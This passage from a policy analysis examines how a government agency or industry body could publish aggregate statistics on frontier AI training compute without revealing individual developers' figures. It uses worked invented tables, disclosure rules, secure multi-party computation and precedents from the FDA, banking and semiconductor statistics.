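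A competitor can often make a much more precise estimate. Suppose an energy table reveals the electricity use of one AI campus, and the trade press has reported which chips it contains and that its owner uses it only for training. A rival with the same chips might know from experience that they achieve between 35% and 45% of full speed. It could then estimate the campus's yearly training compute to within about 13%, so the table would fail a p-percent rule with p set at 15. An agency that publishes energy figures for areas with large AI campuses would therefore need to test whether the figures disclose compute as well as electricity use.

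## A worked table for frontier training compute

A compute agency would receive far fewer filings than the 1,400 or so that EIA expects from data centres. To show how much it could publish, suppose eight developers each report the compute used in the largest training run they finished during the year. The figures are invented and given in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Total |
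|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 124 |

A's run uses ten times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The agency sets p at 20, so no developer should be able to estimate the compute of another's run to within 20%.

### Publishing the total

B has the best chance of working out the size of A's run. It can subtract its own 30 from the total of 124 and learn that A's run was at most 94. That estimate is 44 too high because it includes the six smaller runs. The p-percent rule requires an error of at least 10 (20% of A's 50), so the total passes.

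The total fails if B can estimate the smaller runs well. If B knows the sum of the six to within 20%, its error is at most 8.8, and it can place A's run between 41.2 and 58.8. The total passes only if B's estimate of the six is uncertain by at least 23% (10 ÷ 44). Good public estimates therefore make an official total riskier to publish, and an agency might have to stop publishing a previously safe series because an outside institute had improved its methods.

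Developers can cause the same problem by publishing their own figures. If C, D and E published theirs, B could subtract those too. Its estimate of A would then be too high by only the combined 6 units of F, G and H, so the total would fail even the ordinary p-percent rule.

Dividing the total into groups gives A less protection. Suppose A, B, C and E have their headquarters in one region and the other four in another:

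| Developers | Total | Error the agency requires | Error if the rival knows only its own run | Error if it also knows the smaller runs to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 124 | 10 | 44 | 8.8 |
| A, B, C and E | 106 | 10 | 26 | 5.2 |
| D, F, G and H | 18 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 |

Both regional totals pass the ordinary rule but fail the stricter one. In the second region, F could work out that D's run of 12 was between 11.4 and 12.6.

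No other grouping would pass the stricter test. With p and q both at 20, a group fails if the runs below its top two total less than its largest run. For A and everyone smaller, those runs total 44 and the largest is 50. The figures are 24 and 30 for B and everyone smaller, 12 and 20 for C and everyone smaller, and the pattern continues down to the smallest developers. Leaving anyone out of these groups only reduces the protection.

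### How well rivals can estimate the other runs

Public estimates of individual training runs are not yet accurate enough to make the total fail. Epoch AI's best grade allows an error of a factor of 3, and C alone accounts for 20 of the 44 units that protect A. With that margin of error, B could place C's run only between about 7 and 60, which is too wide a range to give B a close estimate of A's run.

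On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

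backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series, reworked the estimate on the assumption that the true figure was a quarter of that. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models may well have used more.

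Outsiders know more about how much computing capacity each company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. It gives each estimate as a range, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, that has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Range relative to the central estimate |
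|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | −28% to +25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | −36% to +61% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | −29% to +44% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | −39% to +64% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | −10% to +14% |

Suppose these central estimates were the companies' actual filings and an agency published their sum. To work out OpenAI's capacity, Google DeepMind would need to estimate the other three companies' capacities. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates for those three are independent, the sum of those estimates could be off by about 19% in one direction and 30% in the other. That is close to the 20% in the invented example, but the published total would pass the stricter test because DeepMind's estimate of OpenAI's capacity could still be off by at least 30%.

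The five companies are much closer in size than A to H, so the smaller ones provide more protection. A total for computing capacity would therefore probably be safer to publish than one for the largest training runs. The margin is not large, though. If Google, which rents computing to Anthropic, knew Anthropic's capacity exactly, its estimate of OpenAI's capacity might be off by as little as 23%.

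### The largest run, the median and counts

Forecasters would most like to know the size of the largest run, but publishing it would reveal A's figure. Even readers who weren't sure which developer ran it would learn an upper limit for all eight.

A median can reveal a company's figure even though it ignores the extremes. With eight developers, it is the average of the fourth and fifth, D and E, which is 9. If D knows that it and E are in the middle, it can double 9 and subtract its own 12 to get E's 6. E can work out D's run in the same way. With seven or nine developers, the median would be one company's exact figure.

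Counting the developers in each tenfold size band reveals much less. The agency would report that four developers had a largest run between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and four had one between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸. Readers who already ranked the developers correctly would learn that A's run was between 10 and 100 units, which they probably knew. They would learn most about D, whose run is close to a boundary. Someone who had thought it was between 6 and 24 units could narrow that to between 10 and 24.

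The agency would have to test the counts together with anything else it published. B knows from the total alone that A's run was at most 94. If the agency also published the counts, B could work out that C and D used at least 10 each and the four smallest at least 1 each, which would lower the limit to 70. That is still 40% above A's true figure, so A would remain protected, but narrower bands would lower the limit further.

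### The geometric mean

The geometric mean of the eight runs is the eighth root of their product. The product is 12,960,000, so the geometric mean is about 7.7. The ordinary mean is 15.5, two-fifths of which comes from A. When the largest company is 50 times the size of the smallest, the geometric mean gives a better idea of a typical company.

The geometric mean also protects A better than the total does. To recover A's run, B would raise the published figure to the eighth power, then divide by its own 30 and by its estimates of the other six runs. Errors in those estimates multiply, whereas with a total they add. If each estimate is within a factor of 1.2 of the truth, the result can be off by a factor of up to 1.2⁶, or about 3, so A's run could be anywhere from 17 to 149. With the total, the same estimates would place it between 41 and 57.

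In practice, some errors would cancel. If each estimate were typically off by a factor of 1.2, independently of the others, B's figure for A would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6 if B used the geometric mean and by about 9% if B used the total.

Much of the extra protection comes from the smallest developers. Overestimating H's run by 20% would add only 0.2 units to B's estimate of the sum, but it would change the answer B gets from the geometric mean by a factor of 1.2. Small developers often release their models for download, which makes their compute easier to calculate. If B knew F, G and H exactly, the largest possible error would fall from a factor of 3 to about 1.7.

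An agency should publish either the total or the geometric mean, but not both. An outsider who knew the six smallest runs and the total would know only that A and B together used 80. If the agency also published the geometric mean, the outsider could work out that A's and B's runs multiply to 1,500, so they must be 50 and 30.

### When only one developer grows

Suppose A's largest run triples to 150 in the second year and the other seven developers report the same figures as before.

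| Statistic | Year one | Year two | What a reader learns who knows that only A changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 124 | 224 | A's run grew by 100 |
| Geometric mean | 7.7 | 8.9 | A's run tripled |
| Median | 9 | 9 | Nothing |
| Developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 | 4 | Nothing |
| Developers from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 | 3 | A left this band |
| Developers at 10²⁸ FLOP or more | 0 | 1 | A's run is at least 100 |

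The geometric mean rises by a factor of 1.147, and 1.147⁸ is about 3. Anyone who knows A's old figure, and knows that the other figures didn't change, can therefore work out A's new figure from either the total or the geometric mean. A reader with both of these doesn't need the old figure, because only 50 triples when it rises by 100.

The ordinary test would not catch this, because the second-year total passes. The six smaller runs still add up to 44, and the rule now requires 30. The agency also has to test the change between the two years, and that change fails because it comes from a single developer. If the other seven had doubled their runs, the total would have risen by 174, including 44 from the six smallest. The rule would have required only 20, so the change would have passed.

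Outsiders are unlikely to be certain that seven companies' training compute stayed the same, but they can follow much of what each company does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. It also estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. A company can spend more without doing a larger training run, so this evidence is only suggestive, but an agency has to assume that rivals will use it.

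Rounding hides a change in the geometric mean well. If the agency publishes 7.7 and then 8.9, readers can calculate that A's run grew 2.9- to 3.5-fold. If it rounds to 8 and then 9, A's run could have grown by anything from almost nothing to 6.6-fold, because the calculation raises any rounding error to the eighth power.

If A's run tripled again in the third year, to 450, the rule would require an error of 90, but the smaller runs would still provide only 44. The agency would have to withhold the total in the year when forecasters most wanted it.

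### Pooling two years

The agency could publish one total covering both years, which would prevent readers from subtracting one year from the other. The EPA's rules mention multi-year averages as a way of releasing confidential data. The two-year total is 348, of which A contributed 200, B 60 and the other six 88. It passes the p-percent rule, which requires the other six to contribute at least 40.

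A remains just as dominant when the two years are pooled. If B knew the six smaller developers' figures to within 20%, it could estimate A's two-year total to within 9%, between 182 and 218. But B would still have to guess how to divide that total between the years. If it thought A's largest run had grown between twofold and fivefold, it would place the second-year run between 122 and 181, about 20% either way. With separate yearly totals, it could have narrowed that range to between 141 and 159.

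Pooling two years into one total helps, but it works less well in a field that grows as fast as AI. If a company's sales grow by 3% a year, each year contributes about half of the two-year total, so readers can infer little about the change between them. If a developer's largest run grows fivefold each year, 83% of the total comes from the second year. Pooling a third year hardly helps, because the latest year would still make up 81%.

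The agency would also have to pool years from the start. If it had already published the first year's total of 124, readers could subtract that from the two-year total of 348 to get the second year's. Overlapping periods cause a similar problem. If the agency published one total for years one and two and another for years two and three, readers could subtract the first from the second to get the change from year one to year three, which might come from a single developer. Separate two-year blocks avoid this, but forecasters would get only one figure every two years, and training runs might grow 25-fold in that time.

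### The public estimates an official series would have to beat

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% range is fourfold to sixfold a year. Over three years, training runs would become 64 times larger at the low end of that range and 216 times larger at the high end.

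The rate also depends on the models and years in the sample. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 across all kinds of AI model. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through 12 well-known models from 2012 to 2026 and gets 3.5-fold a year. Starting from that paper's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026, 3.5-fold annual growth would produce a training run of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2035, and fivefold growth would produce one 25 times larger.

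There are signs of a recent slowdown, which a long-term average can hide. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would have reached about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, the New York Times published a figure that month of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 but only about a seventh of the trend value.

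Grok-3 was unusually large for its time, which probably explains part of the gap. Growth may also have slowed, as both Anthropic's statement and chip sales suggest. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely. Or developers may have done larger runs that outsiders don't know about. Public estimates are not enough to show which explanation is right.

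Public counts of models are older and less certain. Epoch AI believed that 33 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule them out. Only two models on its list were above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

For later dates there are only projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80. GovAI's central estimates for the end of 2028 are 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range of 45 to 148, and 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the true number at the start of 2027 may be towards the low end of Epoch AI's range.

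Epoch AI's projections also leave out models that developers never reveal, and they count several models built on the same pre-training run as one. Many notable public models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI's database listed 70 new base models for 2023 and had compute figures for 44. Its main figure for each model excludes fine-tuning, which Epoch AI records separately, so an official series based on the European Commission's definition would not match Epoch AI's figures exactly.

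### Trend questions the published statistics could answer

The safest statistic to publish is the number of the eight developers in each tenfold band of training compute. A coarsely rounded geometric mean is also reasonably safe. The total is safe only while the developers have poor estimates of one another's compute.

Counts would be most useful for showing how many companies and models a threshold covers. Regulators need this number to plan their staffing, and a projection of 10 to 80 models is a weak basis for planning. An agency with complete filings could give the exact number, including models that developers use internally but have not released, and would not need to leave 22 models undecided.

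Counts by band would also give a rough measure of growth. If all eight developers' runs grew at the same rate for a year, the counts would change like this:

| Growth of every run | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP or more | Growth that would give the same counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 | Less than 1.7-fold |
| Twofold | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2-fold to 3.3-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.3-fold to 5-fold |
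| Fivefold | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5-fold to 8.3-fold |

Readers would not know the size of individual runs, so they could not calculate the last column, but they could estimate it from the number of moves between bands. Each move up a band represents a tenfold increase. With fivefold growth, three developers move from the lowest band to the middle one and three from the middle to the highest. Six moves across eight developers give an estimated average growth of 10^(6/8), or 5.6-fold. The estimate is imprecise for a single year, because one move more or fewer would change it by about a third. Over three years, the same difference would change the estimated yearly rate by only about 10%.

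That would be enough to show whether growth had slowed sharply since early 2025. If runs were still growing fivefold a year, the counts should soon show several developers above 10²⁷ FLOP. The counts would be based on every developer's filing, whereas the public trend depends on the few runs outsiders can estimate.

The rounded geometric mean would give a better estimate of growth in a single year. If all eight runs grew fivefold, it would rise from 7.7 to 38.7. An agency that rounded to one significant figure would publish 8 and then 40. Readers could work out from these that growth was between 4.1-fold and 6-fold. This range is about as wide as Epoch AI's, but it would describe the latest year instead of an average since 2020.

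The agency would have to calculate that growth for the same developers in both years. If a ninth developer joined with a run of 1 unit, the geometric mean would fall from 7.7 to 6.2, even though the total would rise by less than 1%.

An official count could also show whether the leading companies are increasing their lead. Epoch AI's projections depend partly on how many models each year use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run. The historical median is three, and Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from three to more than 50. In the invented example, five developers are above a tenth of A's run in the first year and three are in the second. Publishing that count would show that A's lead was growing without giving its size, but it could help companies near the threshold estimate A's run. If E knew it was the fifth developer in the first year, it could conclude that A's run was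 less than ten times its own, or less than 60, which is only 20% above the true figure.

Industry-wide figures could help test McCandlish's claim that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has been rising by 14 points a year at the frontier. If it kept rising at that rate while the geometric mean of training compute hardly moved, better methods would be the likely explanation. If both accelerated, the claim would be harder to defend. Because the figures cover the whole industry, they could not separate one developer's methods from another's.

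Developers have started to publish pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and could be used alongside compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's record the month after OpenAI published its own. Pretraining loss misses improvements that come later in training. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A compute series that included reinforcement learning would cover some of what the loss figures leave out.

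None of the safe statistics would give the size of the largest run. The counts would only place it in a tenfold band, no narrower than the range around one of Epoch AI's best estimates. A leader growing fivefold a year would take about 17 months to cross such a band, and the counts would not show its growth until it did. Forecasters would still do better with outside estimates of the largest run, unless the leading developer agreed to publish its figure or the agency released it after a delay.

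A national total or geometric mean also wouldn't show how much capability a particular developer gets from its compute. Researchers need compute and capability figures for the same model, which Costa could rarely find. They can't fill the gaps with compute estimates based on test scores. Epoch AI says to leave those estimates out of such studies because they already assume a relationship between compute and performance.

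## Options when too few companies file

The hypothetical agency can publish a total for its eight developers in the first two years but not in the third, when A's largest run reaches 450 units and the other seven add up to only 74. It can never publish A's figure separately. Agencies and industries with very few respondents have still found several ways to publish some information.

### Publishing later

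Training compute figures lose their commercial value quickly. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, this year's largest run will be 20% of the size of next year's and 4% of the size of the following year's.

Readers can use an old figure to estimate the size of later training runs. The table assumes that they know the exact size of the old run and that runs have since grown fourfold to sixfold a year, which is Epoch AI's 90% range.

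| Age of the figure | Old run as a share of the largest run now | Range for the largest run now, relative to a fivefold projection |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20% | −20% to +20% |
| Two years | 4% | −36% to +44% |
| Three years | 0.8% | −49% to +73% |

Even after two years, this range is narrower than the margin of error on Epoch AI's best estimates, so delay protects a company less than it first appears. In practice the range would be wider, because a single developer's training runs grow in jumps and may not follow the industry trend.

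Delaying publication harms the public most when the trend changes. If annual growth in the compute used for the largest training run slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold, forecasters who projected a two-year-old figure at the old rate would overestimate that compute by a factor of four. But old figures are as good as new ones for some research. For example, researchers could use two-year-old compute and capability figures for the same model to study how the two were related at the time.

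Delayed publication has a precedent in banking. Banks that borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window worry that depositors will take it as a sign of trouble. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to publish each borrower's name and the amount, but only about two years after the loan. Other official figures are old because they take time to compile. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects each year's sales of antimicrobial drugs for farm animals by the following 31 March and has until the end of that December to publish a summary, under the rule in eCFR's *Annual reports for antimicrobial animal drug sales and distribution*. A sale made in January can therefore be almost two years old when it appears in a public total.

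A government that wanted to name developers after a delay would have to tell them so before they filed. CIPSEA's protection does not expire, so an agency that had collected figures under it could never name a company without the company's consent.

The agency should also release all developers' figures for a given year on the same day. Suppose it had already published the first-year total of 124, then released each developer's figure two years after that developer's run ended. Once seven figures were out, anyone could subtract them from 124 to work out the eighth before its release.

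### Asking the largest company for permission

An agency can publish a total that fails its disclosure tests if the companies whose data it might reveal consent. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, which collects practices that US agencies reported in 2004, shows that they used this option cautiously. The Economic Research Service needed written permission from any respondent with 60% or more of a total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics needed its commissioner's approval to use consent at all. The National Agricultural Statistics Service, whose waivers last five years, accepted them only where publication was in the industry's interest. At the Bureau of Economic Analysis, companies granted waivers "on very rare occasions".

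How many companies have to sign depends on how the total is divided among them. The third-year total is 524, of which A contributed 450, B 30 and the other six 44. B can subtract its own run from the total and estimate A's at 494. That is about 10% too high, and the agency's limit rules out estimates within 20% of the true figure. A can only estimate B's run at 74, more than twice the true figure. No other developer's figure is at risk, so the agency needs only A's signature. If B's run had also grown, to 300, A could estimate it to within 15%. The agency would then need both signatures, and either company could block the total by refusing.

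A developer in A's position has little reason to sign, since forecasters and rivals would get most of the benefit. Some companies volunteer information, as Anthropic did in December about its Claude models. But companies are more likely to agree when a figure suits them, so a series that depended on consent would have gaps in its most interesting years. A refusal might also reveal something, since readers would suspect that A's position had changed if it signed for three years and then stopped.

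Asking for consent several years ahead, before companies know what their figures will be, would reduce both problems. The farm statistics agreements do this to some extent, but companies can revoke them at any time.

### A minimum set by law

Congress can also decide in advance what an agency may publish. A 2008 law requires companies that make antimicrobial drugs for farm animals to report their sales to the FDA. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers*, the law bars the agency from naming the companies in its yearly summary. The FDA may report a class of drugs with fewer than three companies only in combination with other classes. A 2016 rule, as published in the eCFR, requires every number in the summary to combine data from at least three companies.

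FDA's *2020 Summary Report On Antimicrobials Sold or Distributed* (2021) gives separate figures for nine classes of drugs that are important in human medicine, ranging from 3,948,745 kg of tetracyclines to 24,176 kg of fluoroquinolones. Three more classes had too few sponsors to be listed separately, so the FDA merged them into a row called "Not Independently Reported". That row came to 2,470 kg, or 0.04% of the total for medically important drugs, so merging them hid little. Merging hid more among drugs that are not medically important, where the row covered five classes and 15% of sales.

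Even with a minimum of three companies, readers could work out one company's sales by combining the published categories with other data, which the FDA calls the "mosaic effect". The FDA also merges categories when this could happen. Canada uses the same minimum but withholds the figures, according to the Government of Canada's *2024 Veterinary Antimicrobial Sales Highlights Report*.

Merging can distort trends when the number of sponsors changes. Pleuromutilins, one of the less important classes, were in the merged row in 2019 but had enough sponsors for their own row in 2020, with sales of 161,723 kg. The FDA's table shows the merged row falling by 34% that year, but sales for the same set of classes fell by only 18%. The overall totals still show trends without this distortion. In its summary for 2024, the FDA reported that sales of medically important drugs had risen 16% in a year but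 were 27% below their 2015 peak.

For compute, a legal minimum number of companies would be public and predictable, unlike the secret limits some agencies use. But a count of companies doesn't reflect their size, so the third-year total of 524 would pass easily. The FDA's rule partly deals with this by adding a general duty to protect confidential information. Congress could leave that duty out of a compute law and accept less protection for the leading developer.

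Merging also requires another category to merge with. The FDA had 19 classes of drugs, and most of those with few sponsors were small. An agency could likewise combine types of AI model, such as video and biological models if each had only two large developers. It could not merge a national total, which is already the broadest category.

### Letting researchers see the filings

An agency can let a few outside researchers analyse the confidential filings instead of publishing more. At the Census Bureau's research data centres, approved researchers take an oath of confidentiality and work in a secure facility with a bureau employee on site. The bureau checks their results before publication. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* describes similar arrangements at other agencies. The Bureau of Economic Analysis gave sworn researchers access to company-level data on foreign investment,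 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics admitted researchers only at its Washington headquarters. The Energy Information Administration had no such programme in 2004.

The main obstacle for compute would be the checks on results that researchers want to take out. A federal health research agency did not let researchers take out any table containing a cell with fewer than 100 observations. No table of frontier developers could meet that standard, and even ordinary disclosure tests would block most of what a researcher might want to report about eight companies.

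Results that draw on many models would be safer. If the eight developers filed figures for each large model over several years, a researcher might have data on 100 models and could publish a curve relating capability to compute. But readers could use the curve and a model's public test score to estimate its secret compute. Epoch AI already makes estimates this way, and a curve based on complete filings might make them more accurate. Before releasing the curve, the agency would have to compare the curve's estimates with the real figures. Some models would fall almost exactly on the curve by chance, but readers wouldn't know which ones, so the typical error would be the best guide to how much the curve revealed.

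It would also be hard to find suitable researchers. Many of the people who know most about frontier training have worked for a developer or may do so later, and they could not forget what they had seen. The threat of prison might stop them from passing on a rival's figure, but not from using it to make better guesses. Other researchers could not check their results without the same access. The agency could partly solve this by asking two approved teams to study the same question separately.

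### Adding up figures that nobody sees

All the options so far require companies to trust an agency with their figures. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods, removes that requirement by letting several parties calculate a result, such as a total, without showing one another their inputs.

Suppose companies A, B and C want to add up their runs of 50, 30 and 20 units. Each company splits its figure into three pieces. It picks two at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum equal its figure. If A picks 417 and 288, its third piece has to be 345, because the three add up to 1,050. A keeps 417 and sends one of the remaining pieces to B and the other to C. B and C split and share their own figures in the same way.

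| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 50 | 417 | 288 | 345 | 1,050 |
| B's figure, 30 | 902 | 164 | 964 | 2,030 |
| C's figure, 20 | 73 | 611 | 336 | 1,020 |
| Last three digits of the column total | 392 | 063 | 645 | |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and announces the last three digits. The announced numbers add up to 1,100, whose last three digits give the correct total, 100. The only piece of A's figure that B saw during the exchange was 288, which could have come from any number.

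However, the method doesn't stop companies from working out another company's figure from the total. B and C can still pool their figures and subtract them from 100 to get A's 50, just as they could with a total from a government agency.

The best-known system for totalling company data without revealing each company's figures is in Boston. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with employers to close gender wage gaps, wanted to measure the citywide gap without collecting each employer's payroll. Researchers at Boston University built a web system in which employers' figures are "divided into many different pieces and masked with other random numbers", according to the university's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). The server handled only encrypted data, and the council saw only totals. Employers could use an ordinary spreadsheet and did not have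 to be online at the same time. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) presents the approach as a tool for similar initiatives.

Between 40 and 70 employers took part in each of the first two rounds, in 2015 and 2016. The council still runs the study, and Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* reports a gap of 12 cents for 2025. Massachusetts has since used the technology to collect data under a statewide wage-reporting law, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. These are good precedents for collecting data securely, but they offer little guidance on publishing a total for eight developers, because a total for 40 employers reveals much less about each one.

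Companies could use secure multi-party computation (MPC) to test for disclosure risk as well as to compute the total. The software could apply the p-percent rule to the hidden figures and release the total only if it passed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Secure MPC Webinar Notes* (2019) point out that participants can choose not to reveal a result that is too sensitive.

False figures are a more serious weakness. An agency that holds the filings can compare them with cloud bills and ask about anything odd, but no one can check figures that stay hidden. A dishonest company would also gain an advantage. If A entered 20 instead of 50 in the first-year table, everyone else would see a total of 94, while A could add back the missing 30 to get the true total of 124. To prevent this, auditors would have to check each company's records before it entered its figure.

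The method is therefore most useful where no single agency could collect the filings. American and Chinese developers would be unlikely to send their figures to each other's governments, but both might enter them into a joint calculation after auditors they trusted had checked the figures.

### Statistics run by the industry

Trade associations have long collected members' figures and published totals without government involvement. The EPA cites the American Petroleum Institute, which publishes its members' production and sales of natural gas liquids by state and region. AI developers could publish totals in a similar way through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of them founded in 2023.

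The closest parallel is in the semiconductor industry. Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) began in 1994, with support from trade associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. According to SICAS (2009), 27 chipmakers were voluntary members. Each quarter, every member reported how many silicon wafers its factories could process and how many they had actually started. An outside firm collected the figures, and members saw only the published world totals. Members left out production they had contracted to other chipmakers, to avoid double counting.

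In August 2009 SICAS reported that factories had run at 76.7% of capacity between April and June, up from 55.6% in the previous quarter, so the public could see the recovery from the financial crisis within two months of the quarter's end. SICAS also gave figures by wafer size and by how fine the circuits were, and a separate total for foundries, which make chips designed by other companies.

In 2011 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, stopped contributing to the fab capacity report. It told EE Times that it regarded its capacity by type of technology as a trade secret, though it still published its overall capacity (*SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report*, 2012). United Microelectronics Corporation, the second-largest foundry, then left too, saying that as the only remaining Taiwanese foundry it would have been "a data pool of one". The memory maker Nanya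 also withdrew.

According to a market researcher quoted by EE Times, the programme covered 88% of the world's chipmaking capacity in the 1990s, 70% just before the Taiwanese companies left, and 57% afterwards. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) warned that the departures invalidated comparisons with earlier quarters in most categories, although readers could partly fill the gap with figures published by TSMC and UMC. The US Semiconductor Industry Association announced the end of the reports in February 2012.

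That same week Intel and AMD confirmed that they had left a separate programme that pooled chip sales, saying it was no longer of value to them. The two dominated the market for PC processors, so each could estimate the other's sales from a combined total. *SIA committed to data programs, says chief* reports that the association looked for a way to pool processor sales that both companies would accept.

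A voluntary pool of AI developers could fail in the same way. If company A in the invented table left in the first year, the total for the other seven would be 74, which would still pass the p-percent rule but omit 40% of the compute. Forecasters also could not tell how quickly the leader was growing. TSMC was willing to publish its overall capacity, which suggests that a pool with less detailed filings might have kept its largest member. A legal duty to file would be more reliable, because a company could not leave when its figure became sensitive.

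### How shared totals can help companies collude

Competitors that exchange figures can also use them to collude. Suppose five companies secretly agree to limit their output to 20 units each. Each company is tempted to produce more. But if a trade association publishes a total of 115 instead of 100, the honest members know that someone has cheated and can respond by raising their own output. The risk of this response discourages cheating and makes the agreement easier to maintain. With only three companies, each honest member would have just two suspects.

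A government can cause the same problem by accident. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help customers find better deals. Average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded in 1997 that publication had probably helped the companies avoid competing on price. A total would have been less useful to the companies than these figures, which named each of them.

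US officials used to offer companies some reassurance. Guidance for the healthcare industry, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 1996 and other industries also followed, said that the agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of price and cost data if:

- a third party managed it
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five companies contributed to each statistic
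- no company accounted for more than 25% of it
- nobody could identify any company's figures from the result

The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, calling it too permissive about information sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same in July. Companies could no longer rely on staying within the guidance's limits for protection, although exchanges outside those limits had never been automatically illegal.

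A pool of frontier developers would have struggled to meet the old limits anyway. In the first-year table, A has 40% of the total. The five companies in Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity are closer in size, but OpenAI would have 28% and Google DeepMind 26%. European practice offers a possible alternative. In 1992 the European Commission objected to British tractor sellers exchanging detailed recent sales figures, but it accepted the exchange of individual companies' figures more than a year old.

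AI developers might have a reason to collude over compute, because each spends billions of dollars trying to keep up with the others. An agreement to train smaller models would save them all money and could leave customers with worse products. Developers might also want to slow down together for safety reasons. They would need the same kind of evidence that everyone was complying, and would face the same antitrust law unless the government exempted them.

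If the law required developers to file their figures with a government agency, filing would not be an agreement between competitors, so developers would face much less legal risk than if they pooled the figures themselves. The published total could still help them monitor one another. Quarterly totals would be more useful for this than yearly ones, because a company that broke an agreement in January would have almost a year's head start before a yearly total revealed the breach.
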